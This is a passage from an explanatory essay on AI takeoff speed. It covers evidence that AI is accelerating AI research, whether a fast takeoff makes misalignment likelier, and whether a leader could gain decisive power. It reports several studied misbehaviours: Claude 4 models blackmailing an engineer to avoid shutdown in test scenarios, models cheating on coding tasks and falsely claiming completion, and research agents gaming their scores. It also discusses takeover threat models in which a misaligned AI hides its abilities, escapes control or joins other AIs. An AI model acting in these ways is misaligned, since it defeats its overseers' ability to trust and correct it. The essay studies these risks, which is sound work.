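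The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. In the published version, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has probably passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is roughly a doubling of the pace due to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If the pace instead stayed at double, eight years of progress would still take four. A single doubling doesn't show whether the acceleration compounds, which is what *r* is meant to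 measure.

Tadepalli thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Counting the added computing power as a separate cause reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This matters for forecasts because a company can't keep multiplying its chips as quickly as it can copy software.

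Greenblatt and Anthropic disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that people would need to work about five times as fast. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. The fourfold gain in the staff poll would be nearly enough by Greenblatt's guess, but far too small by Anthropic's estimate.

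The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests reasoning training as another possible cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. AI coding assistants were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. That would be a one-time speed-up, after which progress would continue steadily at the faster rate. METR's view is partly compatible with this, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025.

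Recent data from OpenAI are harder to explain this way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses how well OpenAI's models, after the first stage of training, predict a fixed set of text from the company's codebase. Since February 2026, the models' errors have been falling about seven times as fast as in 2022–2025. Reasoning training comes later, so it can't directly account for the change. But larger training runs or better data could, and the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from research done by AI.

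### The case for a slower future

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues that this feedback loop is far too weak to cause runaway progress. He calculates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. Ideas get harder to find, and companies have needed exponentially growing resources to maintain the pace of progress, so better AI may be necessary merely to prevent a slowdown.

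Naam also argued in September 2026 that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's findings and OpenAI's data, both from November, weaken the claim that nothing unusual is happening, but neither shows runaway acceleration. His point about resources is stronger, because past AI progress came while spending on chips and researchers rose steeply, and nobody has yet observed what happens when only the software improves. He still expects AI to advance extremely quickly compared with other technologies, and says he could be wrong.

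AI researchers disagree as well. Field and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see unpublished results, but they also work among colleagues trying to automate research, so it is hard to know which group's view deserves more weight.

Naam and Davidson both want better data from AI companies. Davidson proposes a test in which a company would retrain this year's algorithms with last year's computing power and publish how much of the improvement remained. If most of it disappeared, Naam's view would look much stronger.

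## Does a fast takeoff make misalignment itself more likely?

The worked example put the probability of misalignment at 0.6 in a fast takeoff and 0.3 in a slow one. Arguments for a difference like this often mix the claim that speed makes an AI system more likely to have the wrong goals with the claim that speed leaves people less time to correct a system that already has them. Only the first is a reason to raise the probability of misalignment. The second is a reason to raise the probability of failed correction, and using it to raise both probabilities counts the same lost time twice.

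Takeoff speed can affect a system's goals only by changing how much the developers know when they choose the training method, because the same code and data would produce much the same model in 2027 as in 2040. Suppose a company discovers in March that its model hides mistakes from users, works out why, and changes the training data for its September model. The September model never has the flaw, so the work has made misalignment less likely. If the company instead first notices the flaw in the September model and retrains it, it has corrected misalignment rather than prevented it.

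### Fewer rounds of repair

Developers align their models largely by trial and error. They train a model, test it, look for the causes of any problems and change the method for the next model. Suppose each round takes three months. At the ordinary pace, a company gets four rounds for every year's worth of progress. If progress becomes ten times faster but each round still takes three months, the company makes two and a half years' worth of progress in a single round. AI could also shorten the rounds by running tests and analysing the results, so the harm depends on how far fixes to alignment methods lag behind progress in AI.

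The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the lost rounds of trial and error matter much less than they seem to, because trial and error only finds problems people can see. He thinks the hard part of alignment is the problems where everything looks fine. He compares them to an air conditioner that cools the air near it while drawing hot air into the far corners of the house. A typical customer feels the cool air, is satisfied, and may never notice the hot air.

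He illustrates the point with invented numbers. A team can find 80% of a system's problems if it has enough time, and would never think to look for the other 20%. It finds half of the findable problems in the first week, half of the rest in the next two weeks, half of what is left in the next four, and so on.

| Time spent looking | Problems found | Findable problems still missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 40% | 40% |
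| 7 weeks | 70% | 10% |
| 63 weeks | 79% | 1% |
| Unlimited | 80% | none |

After about a year, almost all the problems the team has missed are ones it would never find. Wentworth's critics replied that some problems take months rather than weeks to notice, and that none of the permanently hidden ones might be fatal. If so, extra time could let the team find the last fatal problem. Wentworth answered that it would be a miracle if trial and error could find every fatal problem.

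The two sides can agree on everything in the table and still disagree about takeoff speed. Let *u* be the probability that a system has at least one fatal problem that trial and error would never find, and let *m* be the probability of missing a findable one in the time available. Then:

P(misalignment) = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*

Suppose there is exactly one findable fatal problem. On Wentworth's numbers, a team with one week misses it half the time, and a team with seven weeks misses it one time in eight. If *u* is 0.2, the probability of misalignment is 0.6 for the one-week team and 0.3 for the seven-week team, as in the worked example. If *u* is 0.9, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.91. Someone as pessimistic as Wentworth should therefore expect speed to make little difference to the probability of misalignment, because misalignment is likely at either speed.

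Wentworth does want time to develop mathematical tools for understanding what happens inside an AI system. But he thinks researchers can do most of that without access to nearly human-level AI, so for him the number of years before a takeoff matters about as much as the length of the takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post reconstructing the case for OpenAI's strategy, argues instead that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers could experiment on very powerful systems and might do most of the useful safety work then.

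### Lessons from weaker systems

A fast takeoff could also widen the gap between the last system researchers studied properly and the first dangerous one. A method that works on the weaker system may fail on the stronger one because the stronger one can do new things.

Anthropic has already had a small version of this problem. In 2025, it found that its Claude 4 models sometimes took drastic actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, rather than some part of the training that rewarded such behaviour. Ordinary chats had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but Claude 4 could also use tools and act on its own. In unfamiliar situations, it apparently fell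 back on what it had learned from text about how AIs behave, including science fiction.

In 2022, Soares gave a reason to expect a much more serious version of the problem. He argued that at some point an AI system's abilities would begin to generalise far beyond its training while its alignment would not, which he called the "sharp left turn". False beliefs and bad plans tend to fail, so many different kinds of training push a system towards the same general skills. Nothing comparable corrects a system when it misapplies human values in a new situation. Soares compared this with human evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but also made humans intelligent enough to invent contraception.

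Nobody has observed a sharp left turn, which would be a discontinuity rather than fast progress. If the turn happened within one training run, a company could spend years preparing and still be surprised. Takeoff speed would matter more if the turn were gradual, because in a slow takeoff researchers could study systems that were partway through the turn.

Researchers can test one part of Soares's argument, which is how far alignment training carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They then tried several kinds of training:

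- About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.
- Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons cut it to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1%.
- Conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice worked equally well with only one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour.

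In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

These results count against the idea that alignment never carries over, since training on advice about other people's dilemmas improved the model's own conduct. They also show why repeated rounds of repair are valuable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A company in a hurry could easily have relied on the blackmail test and missed this. Kutasov and colleagues found the better methods by trying many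 versions of the training data, which takes time.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training models on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, after initial training but before the final stages. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AIs. The models and documents differed from Anthropic's, so it is hard to say why Anthropic's improvements lasted and OpenAI's effects didn't.

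Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used a similar stage of training to show that good examples don't fully determine what a model learns. They trained two models on the same examples of good behaviour, but the models generalised to different values because they had earlier been trained on different descriptions of their intended behaviour. A developer who looked only at the examples couldn't tell which values to expect.

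In December 2026, Anthropic's researchers still described this as a general problem. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

There is thus good evidence that alignment training can fail in new situations, but very little on whether it fails more often as the gap in ability grows, because the experiments mostly changed the situation rather than making the model much more capable. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that methods for preventing malicious behaviour will stop working at some unknown level of ability, and that they may all fail together before AI is broadly superhuman. If that is right, good results from today's models are weak evidence about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved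 problem* (2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

### Capability research is easier to score

The mechanisms so far assume that alignment research speeds up less than everything else. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. AI systems improve fastest at tasks with a clear score, and capability research has many such tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best published result rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Lermen argues that a model can't score highly on such a test without being able to do the work. Honesty is harder to score, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Alignment also raises questions that experiments alone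 can't settle, such as what an AI should do when two people it works for give conflicting instructions.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the problem goes beyond a shortage of good tests. Researchers can't give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm just to see what happens, so they have to measure something safer and judge what it implies about the model's behaviour when the stakes are real. In most sciences, later experiments expose a bad judgement, but a company might deploy a misaligned system before anyone discovers the mistake.

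Combining the evidence is hard too. Suppose three experiments all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. The chance that all three mislead is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if they share a false assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared errors to be more common when AIs do the research, because copies of a model have the same training and the same blind spots. Training on human approval also removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

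Current models already make some of these errors. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time that it had finished. These errors are fairly easy to catch. Future AI errors in alignment research could plausibly be harder to catch than human ones, but this is untested.

This argument depends on how much AI speeds up alignment research relative to capability research, rather than on takeoff speed itself. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast and alignment research three times as fast, each year's worth of capability progress comes with less than four months' worth of alignment progress. If AI makes both ten times as fast, alignment keeps up at any takeoff speed. If AI speeds up alignment research more than capability research, faster takeoffs produce better-aligned systems. Nobody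 has measured this ratio for AI research as a whole, but experiments have begun to show how well AI does at alignment research.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., April 2026) tested AI agents on a problem that stands in for people supervising AIs smarter than themselves. A weak model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and the task is to train a stronger model using those labels. The score is 0 if the stronger model does no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

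The large gap between 0.97 and 0.23 isn't a direct comparison of talent, because the agents worked for 800 hours in total and could submit as many attempts as they liked. They also gamed the score. Some changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which were correct instead of using the weak model's labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

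It is also unclear how widely the agents' methods work. The best method, which had scored 0.97, succeeded on new sets of mathematics and coding problems, but another method failed on the coding problems. Wen and colleagues then tried a method that had scored 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, and gained half a percentage point, which could have been chance. The best method has not been tested on a production model. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the 0.78 method poorly, and note that the agents' methods tend to rely on peculiarities of the models and data used to develop them.

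A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), produced methods that transferred better. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten kinds, they also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

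The agents also beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven problems where the researchers submitted ideas. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning score on each problem was typically the best of about 150 attempts.

Every problem in the August experiment already had a public test, which is why a blog version has the more careful title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. The results therefore show that AI can speed up the part of alignment research that Lermen would expect it to. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Each of their training runs took about half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and each round of fixing those would take much longer.

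A company could compensate by giving alignment a larger share of its AI workers. Suppose progress in each field is proportional to labour^0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, and each field's computing power stays the same. Raising alignment's share of the AI labour from 10% to 50% would make alignment research 2.4 times as fast and slow capability research by only 28%. Alignment progress per unit of capability progress would rise a little more than threefold, enough to cancel the ten-to-three disadvantage in the earlier example. This works only if extra AI workers are useful on the problems that have no score, and if the company is willing to slow its capability research.

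Wentworth doubts that this help would arrive in time. He argues that the hard parts of alignment need much the same skills as AI research in general, so AI will become good at both at about the same time, when the takeoff is already under way. Critics replied that AI could do half of the work in both fields before a takeoff begins, and that alignment research might need less computing power. The experiments partly support the critics, since AI was doing useful alignment research by April 2026, although not the kind Wentworth considers hard.

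### Passing flaws to successors

When models help build their successors, a small flaw in one could become a larger flaw in the next. Anthropic says that under full automation, rare misalignment could become more frequent and less understood in this way until people lose control. It also describes an alternative in which well-aligned models find solutions that humans have missed.

The outcome depends on whether the flaw grows or shrinks with each generation. Suppose a flaw affects one decision in a thousand. After ten generations, it would affect almost 6% of decisions if each generation made it 1.5 times as common, but about three in 100,000 if each made it 0.7 times as common.

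Calendar time does not appear in this calculation. Ten generations pass the flaw on ten times whether they take six months or ten years. Speed makes the outcome worse only if it leads people to check less between generations, so that a flaw that would have shrunk grows instead.

Some people argue that flaws in an AI system's alignment would naturally shrink. A system whose goal is to work out what people would want if they understood the situation better, and then to do that, would have a strong reason to improve its understanding of human values, especially before doing anything drastic. On this view, a roughly aligned system would help to correct its remaining flaws, and a fast takeoff would put a huge amount of intelligence to work on alignment. But this works only if the original goal is close enough to the right one. A system that had learned to seek approval would use its intelligence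 to get better at winning approval.

Evidence about what happens between generations is scarce, but Chen and colleagues tested a single step from one model to the next. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 approaches, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

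The result supports the hope that each generation can help align the next. However, the two models were very close in general capability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of it. The measurements also covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so they would not have revealed an unknown flaw.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that older models can help to align newer ones only if the gap between them stays small, and that small steps help even when the takeoff is fairly fast. A company that trained and checked many intermediate models over four months might therefore be safer, in this respect, than one that made a single large jump over two years.

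### When fast takeoff and easy alignment go together

A fast takeoff could also be evidence that alignment is easy. In an online exchange about a takeoff forecast, one participant pointed out that a software intelligence explosion requires high returns to research. Research would have high returns if small experiments predicted the results of large ones and theory worked well in practice. Both would also help alignment researchers. If small experiments were misleading, AI progress would be slower and alignment would take more work. The forecaster mostly agreed and acknowledged leaving this connection out of the forecast.

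In this case, high returns to research would cause both a fast takeoff and easier alignment, but the speed itself would not make alignment easier. A fast takeoff would still be a reason to expect easier alignment, but deliberately slowing a particular takeoff would not make alignment any harder.

The correlation doesn't always reduce the risk. Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and a fast one leaves time for two units of alignment work while a slow one leaves time for six. Suppose also that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard.

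| Work needed if easy, if hard | Chance of success if unrelated to speed | Chance of success if fast always means easy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, 5 units | 75% | 100% |
| 4 units, 8 units | 25% | 0% |

When the requirements are low, alignment fails only if takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and the correlation rules out that combination. When they are high, alignment succeeds only if takeoff is slow and alignment is easy, which the correlation also rules out. In both cases, the correlation removes any effect of takeoff speed on whether alignment succeeds.

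The forecaster made an important exception for the possibility that intelligence has a small, simple core that someone could discover largely from first principles. A single insight could then cause a very fast takeoff, and alignment would be harder, presumably because the new system would be unlike anything researchers had studied. The history of AI gives this scenario only limited support. Anthropic observes that paradigm-shifting ideas have come years apart and that most progress is incremental, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it.

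There is also some reason to doubt that returns are equally high in capability and alignment research. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones in capability research, as they did for GPT-4. In alignment research, the agents' methods carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large in one experiment but gave no clear benefit on a production model in another. If small experiments remain much more reliable for capability than for alignment, research could have high enough returns for a fast takeoff without making alignment easy.

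## Would a fast takeoff give one AI system or one group decisive power?

A misaligned system can take over only if nobody else is strong enough to stop it. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a fast takeoff makes this more likely because it widens the gap between the leading AI project and its rivals.

The argument depends on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff. A one-month lead would let the leader finish a three-day takeoff before the runner-up begins, but would hardly matter in a takeoff lasting thirty years. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another part of the reading-group guide, notes that leaders in the historical technology races Bostrom considered were typically a few months to a few years ahead. A takeoff lasting days would therefore usually have a clear winner, while one lasting months might not.

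Takeoffs lasting days now look very unlikely. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a forum post, argues that scientific and engineering projects take longer than that. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also dismisses such takeoffs, because computing power is limited and training a leading model takes about three months. The leader's head start could therefore be about as long as the takeoff.

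### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival when a takeoff begins, and the takeoff fits ten years of progress into one. If the rival goes through the same takeoff three months later, the leader is still three months ahead, but that lead now equals two and a half years of progress at the pace before the takeoff. If software then reaches a limit, the leader stops improving and the rival catches up three months later.

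The gap in ability also depends on whether progress speeds up or slows down during the takeoff. The table below applies the earlier growth equation to two companies with equal numbers of chips, one of them three months ahead. As before, the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

| *r* | Leader's software improves 1,000-fold after | Rival's improvement by then | Leader's advantage |
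|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 53 months | 900-fold | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 10 months | 130-fold | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 6.3 months | 14-fold | 70 times |
| 3 | 2.7 months | none | 1,000 times |

Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective computing power produces a jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On that scale, a 70-fold advantage equals about three-fifths of a jump, which doesn't sound like enough to dominate the world. But if *r* stayed at 1.2 until the leader's software had improved a millionfold, the advantage would be about 6,000-fold, or one and a quarter jumps. The equation ignores the time training runs take, so its estimates of the largest gaps are probably too high.

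Even with a big enough gap, the leader has only three months to act once its software stops improving. It might have less time if its findings leak. A rival that stole the finished model and had enough chips to run it would catch up as soon as its copy was working.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Leads of several months are normal today. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were an average of four months behind the best closed models in early 2026.

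The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports similar gaps. In April 2026, CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from six months earlier, and that it matched an Anthropic model from four months earlier in hacking.

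Some measures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index concluded that it had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, as Business Today (2026) reported. But a small difference in scores can hide months of progress when all the best models do well on a test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level science questions and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93%. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, which matters more for a takeover, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

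Which of the leading American companies is ahead depends on the task. Mythos Preview beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% on the test of working attacks, but trailed it slightly, by 66% to 71%, on a set of hacking puzzles. These figures exclude models the companies were still keeping private.

If progress became ten times faster and these lags stayed the same length, a seven-month lag would equal almost six years of progress at the recent pace. That is roughly the gap between GPT-3 and the models of 2026.

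The lags could also get longer, because Chinese companies owe some of their progress to American ones. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on another model's output) as sources of this progress. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Distillation would become much harder if an American company stopped offering its best models to the public.

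Access to chips also affects how quickly companies can develop new models. The Chinese company Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Even so, one expert on China described the American lead as "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press article *China closes the technology gap with the US* (Chan and Castillo, 2026).

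### Would slightly weaker systems come first?

Christiano argued in 2018 that nobody would leap ahead of the rest of the world. He reasoned that before anyone could build a system capable of taking over, someone would be able to build a slightly worse one that was almost as useful. Companies would have good reason to build and sell it. By the time the more capable system appeared, armies, companies and governments would already be using others nearly as good. A system that could have overpowered the world of 2018 would then face much stronger opposition.

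Christiano had made a related argument about size in Grace's reading group in 2014. He argued that a small group with better technology usually falls behind in the end because everyone else together does more research. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. That is equivalent to a budget of $10 trillion, which he called a modest fraction of world output. A thousandfold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

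A reader replied that a project needn't outproduce the whole economy if it can defeat the armies or steal what others make. Christiano thought a very productive company was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start stealing the world's resources. The company's size also matters, since one that spends $100 billion a year would need to become only 100 times as productive to match the same $10 trillion.

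Christiano allowed for an exception. If AI research suddenly became the world's most valuable resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this unlikely, but agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. He mainly disagreed with Bostrom about whether such a takeoff will happen.

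Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that weaker versions of a technology can exist without changing much. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which summarises their debate, includes the atomic bomb among his examples, because it went from impossible to city-destroying without a slightly worse bomb in between. He added that regulation can keep useful but imperfect systems off the market, while a system capable of taking over would not need regulatory approval. A misaligned system might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to win. In either case, outsiders would see ordinary progress followed by a sudden jump.

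Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed longest about what the difference between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Yudkowsky argued that a fairly small change in brains separated chimpanzees, which use simple tools, from humans, who build nuclear power stations, so a small improvement in AI might have an equally large effect. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so there was little pressure toward even a simple change that would have made them much better at it. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so he expected them to find such improvements early.

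So far, AI has developed more as Christiano expected. Several AI companies have systems that do most of their programming, and these came before any system that could take over the world. Yudkowsky's threshold could still lie ahead.

### Can a gradual takeoff produce a winner?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a decisive advantage was possible even if Christiano was right about gradual progress. He assumed that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that for the past few centuries, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 times as fast, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it were 100 times as fast, a lead of about four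 months should be.

Leads of that length are common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought an AI company could keep one for several years. It would use everyone else's published discoveries, keep its own discoveries secret and fund itself with investors' money. Spies and leaks would still help its rivals, but he didn't expect ideas to leak 10 to 100 times as fast as before. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that some AI project would be able to gain a decisive advantage.

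A few months later, he described a flaw in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the rest of the world discovers 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone starts working ten times as fast, the others can find those 300 ideas in less than four months. The leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

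By Kokotajlo's reasoning, a three-year lead at the faster pace would be worth 30 years at the old pace and would probably be decisive. But a lead of less than four months at the faster pace would be worth only three years at the old pace, which is no more than the leader had before.

Kokotajlo compares the leading company and its rival to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if each company makes all of its own progress. If most progress came from published research instead, it would be like a wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of their acceleration. The distance would then grow only slightly, and the gap in time would shrink dramatically.

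Epoch AI's data may show a small version of this effect. The best open-weight models were eight points behind the leading models on its index of AI ability, and the average lag was four months. Leading models would need about seven months to gain eight points at the rate Epoch AI measured for them after September 2024, which was 14 points a year. The shorter lag suggests that they had recently improved faster than that rate.

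Kokotajlo found that his argument, once corrected, pointed to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion. The more widely a takeoff is spread across companies and countries, the harder it is for any of them to keep a decisive lead. He still thought a company could gain one if it did a large enough share of the important research. He guessed that 30% at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

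The flaw is much less damaging to Bostrom's argument about a fast takeoff. If a company's own AI systems do most of the research and it keeps the results secret, its lead in time stays roughly constant while its lead in ability grows.

### Software, chips and factories

How much of its own progress the leader makes depends on which feedback loop drives the takeoff. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill compare three cases.

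| What drives the takeoff | Who controls it | Likely countries |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms | United States |
| Software and chip design | The same owners, with some influence for chip-industry suppliers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands |
| Software, chip design and chip production | All of these, plus much of the industrial base | The above, China, the Gulf states and many others |

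A software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company, since the leader needs little from anyone else. Once progress depends on better chips, the leader needs firms such as TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. These firms could refuse to cooperate or demand something in return.

If progress also depends on producing far more chips, the years needed to build new factories give rivals time to catch up. Davidson and colleagues think countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would matter much more in this case.

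Davidson and colleagues say a software explosion would give the leader decisive power only if it were large enough for the leader to pull very far ahead. In one of their scenarios, software improves rapidly but slows down after about a thousandfold gain, until better and more plentiful chips arrive. A rival three months behind could then catch up before the next new chip factory opened. If software instead improved a millionfold or more within months, the leader might use it to speed up chip design and production and keep its lead.

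In the worked example, the chance of a decisive advantage was 50% in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one. A difference that large is most plausible if software improvements alone drive the fast takeoff and software can improve enormously before it reaches a limit.

### Who or what would hold the power?

Davidson and colleagues warn that the heads of the leading company could use obedient AI to stage a coup. A state could also use it to dominate its rivals. These dangers don't involve misalignment, so they don't count towards the second step of the three-step argument.

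The argument holds only if the AI itself gains power against its developers' wishes. If the leading company's best model is misaligned, it might use the company's lead for its own goals. It would first have to escape the company's control or get people there to act on its behalf without realising it. Kokotajlo thinks a company could take over a government without fighting a war, through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". He usually imagines that AI has already taken over the company.

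Many copies of a model, or many different AI systems, could also take power together. Grace points out that the copies of one AI could together be far more capable than humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because different people control them. A company in Brazil and a ministry in France might use the same model for opposite purposes. But divided control protects people only while the copies keep serving their separate users. Kokotajlo later gave more attention to a scenario in which powerful AI systems decide to join forces and overthrow the human order.

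Close competition between companies wouldn't prevent their AI systems from forming a coalition. If five companies have equally capable misaligned systems, no single system has a decisive advantage, but the five together might. It is unclear whether systems with different goals could trust each other enough to cooperate. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did coordinate without permission, but they all belonged to OpenAI.

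### From capability to power

A large lead in ability does not guarantee power. Clara Collier, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine *Asterisk*, objects that a takeover depends on the defenders and physical experiments as well as the attacker's intelligence.

Suppose the leading AI designs a new weapon in an afternoon, but perfecting it takes ten rounds of testing at two weeks each. The weapon is ready after 20 weeks, and by then a rival that was three months behind has caught up. Greater intelligence might reduce the number of tests, but it can't make a chemical reaction finish sooner or a virus spread faster in a test population. Hacking and persuasion avoid most of this delay, so an AI with only a three-month lead would probably rely on them.

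The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project. One member of Grace's reading group thought the Americans could have dominated the world if they had attacked immediately. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Today's nuclear powers would be even harder to defeat. An AI would have to find and disable their nuclear weapons, stop them from using the weapons, or accept the destruction they would cause.

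An AI might also take risks that people would refuse. Bostrom considered a superintelligence more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. A reader gave the example of the United States in 1945, which would probably have rejected a plan with a 50% chance of world domination and a 50% chance of destruction. An AI that cared only about the average outcome might accept such a plan.

The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are a more worrying precedent. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each began with only a few hundred men. Members of the reading group disagreed about how much Spanish technology explains, since the Spaniards also took rulers hostage, brought diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and gained many local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have human allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up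 in charge afterwards. An attacker with a modest lead can therefore win if the defenders are divided, while a much larger lead might not be enough if they recognise the threat and cooperate.

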